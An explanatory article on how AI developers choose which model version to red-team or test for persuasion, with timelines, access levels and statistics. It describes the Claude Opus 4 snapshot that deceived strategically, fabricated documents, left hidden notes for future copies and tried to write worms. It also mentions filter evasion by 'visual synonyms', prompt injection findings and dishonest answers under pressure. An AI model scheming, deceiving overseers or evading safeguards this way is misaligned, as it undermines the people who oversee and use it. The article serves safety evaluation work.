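# Whether human red-teaming and persuasion studies must be repeated for each new version of an AI model

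## Model versions and the two kinds of human test

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test a new model for dangerous behaviour before they release it. Some of these tests depend on people. In human red-teaming, testers (often subject experts) try to draw harmful or unintended behaviour from the model. In a persuasion study, members of the public talk with the model while researchers measure how much the conversation changes their beliefs or behaviour. Either kind can take from a few days to several months, and the developer usually keeps working on the model in the meantime. By the time the testers have written up their findings, the company may be about to release a version they haven't tested.

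Frequent releases make the problem worse. Anthropic published the safety results for version 5.1 of its Claude Fable model in September 2026 and announced version 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A research team that started a persuasion study the day 5.1 came out could easily have needed the whole period in which it was the current version to recruit participants, run the experiment, question them again a month after their conversations and analyse the results.

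### How a released model comes about

A language model starts with pretraining, a very large training run in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Claude Opus 5 was pretrained on a mix of public material from the internet, other datasets and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which the developer reports its tests of the model. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how a model answers, follows instructions and refuses. Anthropic used this stage to turn Opus 5 into an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values.

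Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, at intervals during training. Two snapshots from the same training run can behave quite differently because the later one has had more training. Developers also make variants for testing, especially the helpful-only version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Towards the end, one snapshot becomes the release candidate, the copy that the company means to ship unless a test finds a reason not to. Anthropic also evaluates several earlier snapshots and bases its final decision on the candidate's capabilities and the trend across snapshots. For a model that does not advance the frontier, the company may skip its most laborious investigations, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

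Users get the candidate together with safeguards, which include refusal training inside the model and filters, monitoring and account rules outside it. Much can lie outside the model, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has the stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) block most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. A tester who asks Fable a biology question may therefore get an answer from Opus 5. So "final version" has to mean the exact model together with its settings and safeguards.

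Models also keep changing after release. A point release is a small numbered update to a model already in use, such as the step from 5.1 to 5.2. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with a larger drop for cybersecurity (about 60%) than for biology (about 40%). Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That may well be right, since a filter can improve by no longer blocking harmless requests. But a red-teamer who had listed in September which prompts Fable blocked could not have assumed that the list was still accurate in November.

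### What a red-teaming campaign consists of

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, organises red-teaming campaigns with outside experts. The company first decides what it wants to find out and which threat models (accounts of who might do harm, to whom and by what means) matter, then recruits experts accordingly. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. It must also choose which version of the model to give the testers, which involves trade-offs.

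The testers next receive instructions, which may describe the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the risks to concentrate on and the form in which to report. Some campaigns let testers explore freely, while others assign topics and threat models. Testers may work in the ordinary chat window, on a special platform that shows several answers side by side, or through an API that lets them send many prompts in quick succession.

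A tester then asks for something the model should not provide, looks at the answer, rephrases the request and tries again. Red-teamers testing an earlier DALL-E system found that they could get past its defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

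For each finding, the tester records the prompt and the response (or the whole conversation), the kind of risk, a severity rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasoning behind the rating. Company staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the response breaks it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave. All these steps require judgement, and Ahmad and colleagues expect it to become harder because rating the danger of an expert-level answer requires expertise.

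Most of the expense is the time of people with scarce knowledge. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a related expert exercise, in which 16 participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. The task was roughly 16 hours' work, and graders then had to assess the reports.

A red-teaming campaign produces a list of failures. Red-teamers of GPT-4o, for example, found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked. Such a finding proves that the failure can happen. It doesn't establish how often the failure will happen once millions of people use the product, or what the testers missed.

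Counting successes in a red-teaming campaign does not give the probability that the model will fail after release, because the attempts are not a random sample of the requests it will meet. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts were independent random draws from those requests, solving (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 would give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. But testers choose each prompt in light of the last answer, follow instructions about where to look, and stop when the budget runs out, whereas an attacker after release may have more patience or a trick that nobody in the campaign thought of. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that draw a response judged harmful, has the same limitation. A rate of 4% describes what particular testers achieved, with a particular amount of effort, against a particular version.

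### What a persuasion study consists of

A persuasion study is a randomised experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three of them, with a total of 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The participants were British adults recruited as online crowd-workers. Each one rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a percentage scale before and after a conversation. In the treatment group, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for a set position. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

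Some people would give a different answer the second time whatever happened in between, which is why the study needs a control group, whose members had no persuasive conversation. Chance alone decides who lands in which group, so the two groups resemble each other on average in everything but the conversation. The persuasive effect is then a subtraction:

effect = average final opinion in the treatment group − average final opinion in the control group

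If the treatment group ends with an average of 62 on the scale and the control group with 53, the effect is 9 percentage points. Because this is an average, it would be the same if everyone moved by 9 points or if one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move.

Some studies return to their participants later to see whether the change has lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues did this after a month in one experiment and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

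Google DeepMind used a similar design to test its model Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was instructed not to deceive. The control group read information cards that favoured one side and did not interact with a model. Afterwards, participants answered questions and made decisions, including one about committing money. The session ended with a debriefing and a compulsory quiz on it.

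The two teams used different control groups. One compares a conversation against no persuasion, and the other compares it against slanted reading material that might itself change minds, so a nine-point difference in the first would not mean the same as in the second. Comparing two versions of a model requires keeping the whole design constant, including the country and the subject, because the DeepMind team found that results varied with both. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own summary of the work, also cautions that behaviour in these controlled conditions does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

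Persuasion studies need many participants because opinions vary widely between people. For example, if final answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, a study with two groups of 1,000 people would estimate the effect only to within about 2.6 points either way. Measuring opinions beforehand helps because the analysis can account for where each person started, but a study that has to distinguish two similar models still needs a large sample.

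A persuasion study also needs new conversations for each model version. Researchers cannot reuse the old ones, because the new version would have answered differently and the participant would then have replied differently. They also cannot just show people text that the model has written. In the political experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word message from the same model.

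### Tests that run without people

Automated tests have none of these costs. They send a stored set of prompts to a model and score the responses with fixed rules or a second model. Once a test exists, the developer can run it on every snapshot for little more than the price of computing.

Human red-teaming often supplies the material for automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 by taking prompts that human testers had written, having GPT-4 produce many similar ones, and using a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. Automation also makes it practical to compare snapshots of a model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check in which another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberately poor work. The transcripts were drawn at random from tests of two partly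 trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. When OpenAI updated two of its models in October 2026, the contents list of its safety page, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), included mental-health benchmarks that used simulated users in place of people.

A stored test can look only for failures that somebody has already thought of, and a large part of a red-teamer's job is to discover new ones. Stored tests are even less adequate for persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind, an event that no benchmark contains. A program could count manipulative tactics in transcripts instead, but in their studies the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds.

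### Capability and willingness

Capability is what a model can do, and willingness is whether it will do it when asked. If a tester asks a model for an email that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords and the model refuses, the tester learns something about its willingness but not whether the email would have fooled anyone. If the next version complies, its email may be very convincing.

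Developers use helpful-only versions to test a model's ability separately from its willingness. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a campaign of covert political influence, the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one on its own, while the fully trained model refused the task. Either result could change without the other. For example, new refusal training might change the model's willingness within days but leave its ability much the same.

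Human tests measure a model's capability and willingness in different proportions. Red-teaming a released product tests both at once, along with the filters around the model, so an attack may fail because the model was unable to comply, because it refused, or because a filter blocked the request. In persuasion studies, researchers normally instruct the model to persuade, so they measure mainly capability. The DeepMind team makes a similar but not identical distinction between "efficacy", which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed, and "propensity", which is how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not it was told to.

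### Three positions on repeating the tests

A developer whose model changes from version to version can choose from three broad policies for human testing. It can test an early snapshot, while there is still time to act on the findings, and carry the results over, treating them as evidence about the later version without repeating the test. It can insist on testing the final version, because only that version will reach users. Or it can keep the earlier results until there is a material change, a difference between versions that the developer or a rule treats as large enough to require new testing. Under this third policy, it might use a short re-test, a limited trial of the later version, to look for signs that the full test should be repeated.

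## How evaluation teams choose the version to test

Ahmad and colleagues make choosing the version of the model the second of four steps in a red-teaming campaign, after choosing the risks and testers and before preparing instructions and analysing the findings. The risks have to be chosen first because different testers need different versions. A chemist testing whether the model can plan a dangerous synthesis will learn little from a version that refuses to discuss chemistry, whereas a specialist in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) needs a version that does refuse.

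### Four kinds of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, according to how many of the eventual safeguards the testers face.

| What the testers get | What they can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot without safeguards | Which capabilities are emerging, early enough to influence the first rounds of post-training | Without post-training it is hard to use and shows less than the model's full ability; it behaves less safely than the product will; the developer may have to build it specially |
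| A snapshot with some safeguards | Whether refusals work, and what post-training has added to the model's abilities | It still behaves less safely than the product will |
| The model with refusals and filters, before release | Whether the filters work as well as the refusals | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that accompany the released product |
| The released product | How everything works together, including connected tools and action against abusive accounts | Users already have the model when the findings arrive |

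Versions further down the table are more like the released product, but testing them leaves the developer less time to act on the findings. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early findings may be obsolete by release, because the developer has since improved the model or added safeguards. How much that matters depends on who will use the findings. Fifty prompts that drew dangerous answers from a snapshot without safeguards are poor evidence of how the product will behave, but they are very useful to the people about to write its refusal training.

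The top row of the table combines snapshots that have had no post-training with helpful-only versions. A snapshot with no post-training often rambles or misses the point of a question, so testers may underestimate it. A helpful-only version follows instructions, so it gives a much better idea of what the finished model could do for someone who got past its defences, though it is extra work for the developer. A team that wants to measure dangerous ability should therefore ask for a helpful-only version rather than the earliest available snapshot.

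A company can also keep outside experts away from the roughest snapshots. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that internal red-teamers look at the model first, so they can tell the outside experts where to concentrate.

### Matching the version to the question

A request for dangerous help does harm only if the filters let it through, the model agrees to answer and the answer is good enough to use. If *f*, *w* and *c* are the chances of these three things, each given the ones before it, then

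chance that an attempt succeeds = *f* × *w* × *c*

Suppose the filters pass 5% of attempts, the model complies with 10% of those, and 60% of its answers would be useful to an attacker. Red-teamers testing the complete product would succeed in 0.3% of attempts. In 200 independent attempts, they would expect 0.6 successes and have a 55% chance of seeing none. The same 200 requests to a helpful-only version with the filters switched off would produce about 120 useful answers.

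If the team wants to know whether the model can help an attacker, the helpful-only version is the one to test. But the 120 useful answers are not evidence of how well the filters or refusals work, and a team that wants to know that has to test a version that has them.

The formula is less useful for combining the results of separate tests. Refusal training may make a model's answers vaguer as well as rarer, which lowers *c*. An attacker who disguises a request to get it past the filters may receive an answer too disguised to be useful. In either case, multiplying the results of the filter, refusal and capability tests would give the wrong figure for the complete product, so a team that needs that figure has to test the complete product directly.

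Ahmad and colleagues advise teams to choose access with the goals of the campaign in mind, which implies that the right version depends on the question. A helpful-only version with the filters off suits questions about capability. Questions about refusals need a version with its refusal training, with the filters off if they would hide the result. Questions about what users will experience need the product with its exact settings.

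*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a capability test of this kind. The institute disabled the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models before having them attack a simulated company network. It warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with the safeguards on.

Anthropic used two versions of Claude Opus 5.5 for different questions in September 2026. For the influence-campaign test it again used a helpful-only variant, which was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested how the model responds to malicious requests when it works as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools), this time without the extra safeguards that it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused such requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is worrying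 for the refusal training, but the model that customers use also has the production safeguards, and this test could not measure how many of the requests those would have stopped.

Testing a model with one safeguard removed can be useful even when evaluators mainly care about the released product. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested variants of OpenAI's latest flagship model that all shared one underlying snapshot. One had the full production safeguards, another lacked the biology filters, and another had neither the filters nor biology refusals. On a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening, the fully protected variants refused every time, while an early variant without the filters rarely refused. The filters were therefore responsible for nearly all the protection, which SecureBio could not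 have discovered by testing only the product. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio used benchmarks rather than a panel of people, but a study with a panel would involve the same choice between configurations.

Even "the product" can refer to more than one setup. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its chat site than through the API with no system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation). The chat site's system prompt contained safety instructions. Two red-teamers could therefore find different failures in the same snapshot on the same day if one used the chat site and the other used the API without a system prompt.

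The right version for a persuasion study depends on what researchers instruct the model to do, if anything. If they instruct it to argue for a tax policy, an ordinary post-trained version will normally do it, so a helpful-only version may not be necessary. If they instruct it to manipulate people, a version with refusal training may decline or make a weak attempt. The study would then find a small effect, and nobody could tell whether the cause was poor ability or the refusal training. A helpful-only version avoids this problem. For a study of how the model influences people without being told to, the released version with its normal system prompt is the right one, because the study is about the model's default behavior.

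### How developers choose in practice

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested the release candidate alongside other snapshots, including several with safety training and several helpful-only ones. Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic therefore included scores from all the snapshots in its capability assessment, and many of its published results for dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

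If one snapshot scores 70 in biology and 50 in hacking, and another scores 60 and 65, taking the best score in each area gives 70 and 65, a combination that neither snapshot achieved. The method also tends to select scores that are high by chance. If five snapshots were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the five would on average be about 3.5 points too high. For a safety decision, it is better to overestimate these capabilities than to underestimate them, and Anthropic describes the approach as conservative.

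Human tests can't easily follow this procedure, because five expert trials cost about five times as much as one. A team might instead run automated tests on every snapshot and give the strongest one to the experts, but the snapshot with the best benchmark score is not necessarily the one that would help a person most. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 across a suite of biology tasks, yet in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful to the participants and led to slightly more critical errors, though the difference may have been due to chance.

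OpenAI let human testers move between versions of GPT-5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen, quotes the system card as saying that Microsoft's AI red team spent several weeks testing the reasoning version "across multiple checkpoints", with more than 70 experts. The compilation is a convenient guide but not a primary source, since Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. It also notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Red-teamers who follow a model through several checkpoints can see whether a weakness they reported is gone, and they don't have to learn about the model from scratch each time. But an attack that worked on the first checkpoint may fail on the last, so unless somebody retries every attack, the final list describes a mixture of checkpoints instead of the model customers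 will use.

Red-teaming of GPT-4o had covered an even wider range of versions. According to the model's system card, as quoted by miclchen, testers had snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion, from early March to late June 2024. GPT-4o came out on 13 May, so testing continued for about six weeks after launch.

Outside testers usually take the version they are offered, and scheduling probably determines the choice of version as often as principle does. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access to an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 for seven days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received one snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before release. Apollo gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

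xAI chose one late version for everything. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) attributes all of its results to a "near-final release checkpoint". xAI removed the safeguards for tests of dangerous capabilities and used a safety system prompt for tests of refusals, so it did match the configuration to the question. It does not explain how the near-final snapshot differed from the final one. Nor does it describe any human testers. Its persuasion test was a game in which Grok 4 Fast had up to 15 turns to make another AI model say a secret codeword, and it won 12% of the games.

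The settings made a large difference on a test of honesty under pressure. With reasoning on, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time, and adding an instruction to be truthful to the system prompt reduced this to 21%. But xAI writes in one paragraph of the model card that it has implemented this instruction in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction of that kind, so readers cannot tell which figure applies to the product. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which models and system iterations they tested and when, and the Grok case shows why they should also disclose the system prompt.

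### What OpenAI has changed since 2024

The four kinds of access date from a time when public release was the main dividing line. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds an earlier one by dividing a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes (closed computing environments), internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next. A test before public release may therefore be too late for some purposes. If the danger is that a model will misuse the access it has inside the company, the version to test is the one that employees are about to receive.

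OpenAI also wants evidence about models that are still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. In November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations. Their access can include snapshots and some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These arrangements are mostly about whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They do not commit OpenAI to having expert red-teamers attack every snapshot, and other AI models red-team the research sandboxes that OpenAI describes.

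Evaluation teams use human experts more selectively. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, starts with evaluations that the company can run at scale. To judge whether a model has reached a new level of risk, the company also considers expert red-teaming and other costly evidence. The framework treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more capability.

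In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main procedure for severe risks and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The 2026 framework calls the approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and maintains that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, where the evidence may be a pattern across hundreds of accounts. But monitoring shows only who is misusing a model and how often, and measuring how far the targeted people change their minds takes a control group.

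Details of the versions that people test are still incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the day OpenAI released the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. He also mentions two leading experts who found the model weak at thinking up biological threats, but he does not identify the snapshot they used. The choice of snapshot may not matter much for that exercise, provided the model did not refuse the task, but it would matter a great deal to a red-teamer studying refusals whether the test came before or after the adjustment.

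### Allocating one expert panel and one persuasion study

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model at the end of week 10. It can afford one panel of outside experts, who need two weeks, and one persuasion study with 2,000 participants, which takes three weeks plus a follow-up a month later. A usable helpful-only version exists from week 1. By the start of week 5, most of the post-training is complete, and the developer can make a new helpful-only version from that snapshot. The refusals and filters are both ready at the start of week 7.

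The persuasion study measures capability, so it needs a helpful-only version of the model but not the filters. A week 1 start would let the team finish the whole study, including the follow-up, by the end of week 7, while a week 5 start would produce the main results at the end of week 7 and the follow-up about a week after release. The team chooses week 5 because four more weeks of post-training could change how the model argues, and a late follow-up seems a smaller loss than main results from a model that has since changed.

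Dividing the participants to test both versions would give the team a less precise answer to its main question and probably no clear comparison between the versions. If opinions again have a standard deviation of 30 points, replacing two groups of 1,000 with three of about 667 widens the margin of error for each version's effect from 2.6 to 3.2 points. The difference between the versions would have the same 3.2-point margin, so the study would miss a true difference of 3 points more than half the time. The team would also have to wait until week 5 to run the two versions side by side.

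The panel tests whether attackers can get past the safeguards, so it can't start until the safeguards are in place. It works on the protected model in weeks 7 and 8, which leaves two weeks for repairs. After the developer changes a filter or a refusal, its staff can rerun the panel's recorded prompts on the new version. If the panel waited for the released product, any serious hole it found would already be open to everyone, though the test would be slightly more realistic because account enforcement would be running.

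A bad result early on could change this plan. Suppose that in week 2 the automated biology tests put the model close to the level at which the developer's own rules require much stronger safeguards. The developer then needs to know how much the model could really help someone before it decides what protection to build, so the panel should test the helpful-only version at once. The drawback is that no outside expert will have attacked the product's filters when it ships, and the developer will have to rely on its own staff, stored attacks and monitoring after release.

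## The case for testing an earlier version

The main reason to test an unfinished model is that its developer can still change it. If testers find a serious weakness the day before release, the developer can postpone the release, ship the model anyway, or block the prompts the testers used, though other prompts may still work. With two months left, it can retrain the model or build a new filter and then check that the fix worked.

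OpenAI had time to fix some problems before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. Before the launch, OpenAI changed its safeguards and how it handled connected services, and it planned further work on other risks.

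Those repairs were made to software around the model, which is usually quicker to change than the model itself. Suppose a test takes three weeks, retraining takes two and checking the repair takes one. The testers then have to start six weeks before release, when the final version doesn't exist yet.

A model that could automate AI research, or keep itself running outside anyone's control, might do harm while only company staff were using it. For that reason, METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, focused on what further development might produce.

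### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers have rarely had six weeks. METR spent seven days with an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). For o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, OpenAI reports that METR worked on earlier snapshots for 15 days, while METR's own report, as quoted by miclchen, gives three weeks. The two may have counted from different starting points. Testers of o3 also received the launch candidate. The table lists later cases, including tests by CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI.

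| Model and release date | Tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
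| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

These cases may not be typical, since they are only the ones with published durations. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen also quotes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Three weeks is 15 business days, and AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of the recommended period. A persuasion study with a follow-up survey after a month would not fit into any of these periods.

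Developers then had very little time to respond. METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and it finished testing o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, three days before release. Three days is too short to retrain and recheck a large model, so an outside test that late can inform a decision to delay but can do little to improve the model.

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an example of such a fortnight. METR received an early snapshot on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second snapshot was the final version. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

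The early snapshot was useful even though OpenAI didn't ship it. METR's staff read many of its failed attempts to find out whether the model or the test was at fault, and found that some of the tasks were broken. Leaving out seven of them raised METR's main estimate of the final version's "time horizon" from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. A team that first sees a model in the final week before release also has to find the faults in its own test that week.

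A longer test of an earlier version can also find more of the final version's weaknesses than a rushed test of the final version. Suppose, as an invented example, that red-teamers find 30% of the remaining weaknesses in each week of work. One week with the final version finds 30% of its weaknesses, while four weeks with an earlier version find 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of that version's weaknesses. If 80% of the final version's weaknesses were already present in the earlier one, the early test finds about 61% of the final version's weaknesses, twice as many as the late test. The late test does better only if fewer than about 40% were already present. Which test is better therefore depends on how much of what testers find in the earlier version is still true of the final one.

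A developer that wants outside testers to have four weeks with the final version can delay the release by four weeks. But if the testers find a serious problem, fixing it produces a new final version that nobody outside the company has tested, and the four weeks start again. Testing an earlier version makes such a restart less likely, though it can't rule it out.

### The Claude Opus 4 case

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people the model works for. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and tried to write self-propagating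 worms. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy it inside or outside the company.

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. In the model's system card, it attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot being far too ready to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Apollo's tests relied heavily on system prompts, so a model that obeys any system prompt will do badly on them. When Apollo tested GPT-4.5, for example, it used instructions such as "pursue your goal at all costs".

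The snapshot that Apollo received had a fault that Anthropic dealt with before release. Quartz likewise reports that Apollo assessed the model before Anthropic added mitigations to the final version. Apollo has published no results for the released version. Outside experts did advise against releasing Opus 4, as the headline said, but their advice concerned an early version, as Fortune (2025) made clear.

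This is probably the best public example of early testing being useful. An outside group found a severe problem while the developer still had time to change the model. If Apollo had first seen Opus 4 in launch week, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model that its outside tester had advised against. But Apollo may not deserve much credit for the change, since Anthropic already knew about the problem.

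The case is much weaker evidence that the released model was safe. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed, and Anthropic later showed that it had fixed a likely cause. Neither finding shows whether the final version would still have schemed in Apollo's scenarios, and the words "not entirely" in Anthropic's explanation are a good reason to check. The obvious next step was for Apollo to run the same scenarios on the final version, which should have taken less work than the first test because the scenarios already existed.

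### The cost in people

Ahmad and colleagues call red-teaming by outside experts "resource intensive" and warn that organisations with less money may not be able to do it on a large scale. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-5 across several campaigns. Repeating all of that work on five snapshots would have taken over 25,000 hours.

More funding would solve only part of the problem. For one of the GPT-5 campaigns, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to judge how far the model could help someone plan a violent attack. Few people are qualified for this, and most of them have other jobs. Ahmad and colleagues note that the work can also cause psychological harm, because testers have to think like attackers and handle disturbing material. Each additional round exposes testers to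 this risk.

Persuasion studies are easier to recruit for, since members of the public can take part online. A developer that can pay 2,000 participants for one study can probably pay another 2,000 for a repeat. They need to be new people, because the first group has already heard the model's arguments. But each study takes weeks, and the developer can't avoid that delay by spending more.

Cost is a good reason to test few versions, but it doesn't favour an early version over a late one. A developer that can afford only one panel could keep it for the final version. Cost supports early testing only in combination with the argument about lead time.

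OpenAI has had the same testers compare several models in one campaign. In the attack-planning campaign, testers saw answers from GPT-5's reasoning version and from o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged the newer model safer 65% of the time. For o3 and the smaller o4-mini, testers looking for weaknesses in image handling compared near-final snapshots with two older models. They received several snapshots of each new model during the campaign, but OpenAI grouped these together in its results. Reporting them separately could have shown whether the later snapshots were safer than the earlier ones.

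### Reusing what people find

Human work on an early version stays useful for longer if the developer turns it into an automated test. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which turns data into a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then built tests of whether the model could encode a passage that another model could decode, so the red-teamers had to discover the ability only once.

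OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on two sets of prompts from red-teaming campaigns on earlier models instead of doing new human red-teaming. It chose these prompts because recent models still did badly on them. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to 51% of the first set and 46% of the second, compared with 50% and 40% for GPT-4o. Skipping new red-teaming was defensible for a model that OpenAI did not consider to be at the frontier. The results showed that GPT-4.5 resisted these attacks about as well as GPT-4o, which was already in use.

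The scores also show how much a stored set depends on the model that people attacked to create it. The first set came from attacks on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, which gave acceptable answers only 26% of the time. On the second set, which OpenAI had made for a different system, o3-mini scored 61%. GPT-4.5's score of 51% on the first set therefore doesn't mean it was twice as safe as o3-mini, since those attacks weren't aimed at GPT-4.5's own weaknesses.

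Stored prompts also become outdated. On an older collection of human-written jailbreaks, GPT-4.5 scored 99%, and GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both scored 97%. The newer sets drew unacceptable answers about half the time, so the older scores alone would give the false impression that jailbreaks were nearly a solved problem. OpenAI has since used stored tests for a more modest purpose. It reran some of the GPT-5 tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and says they are mainly a check for worrying regressions, with further investigation if a score drops substantially. These checks might still miss an important change.

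Reuse is a strong argument for starting human testing early, because a prompt written in week 2 can be run on every later snapshot. It is a weaker argument for stopping early, because prompts from a panel that tests the final version would be just as reusable for the next model. The GPT-4.5 prompts, for example, came from work on other models.

### The safety margin

Suppose that a helpful-only snapshot performs far below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A few more weeks of training will probably make the final version a little better, but not nearly enough to matter. The developer can then carry the result over, provided that

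snapshot's score + measurement error + largest plausible later gain < danger threshold

A snapshot might score 50 against a threshold of 80 points. If that score could be up to 5 points too low and later training could add at most 10, the final version should score no higher than 65, and the developer doesn't need to know its exact score. But if the snapshot scores 68, the same allowances give 83, and only a test of the final version can show whether it stays below the threshold.

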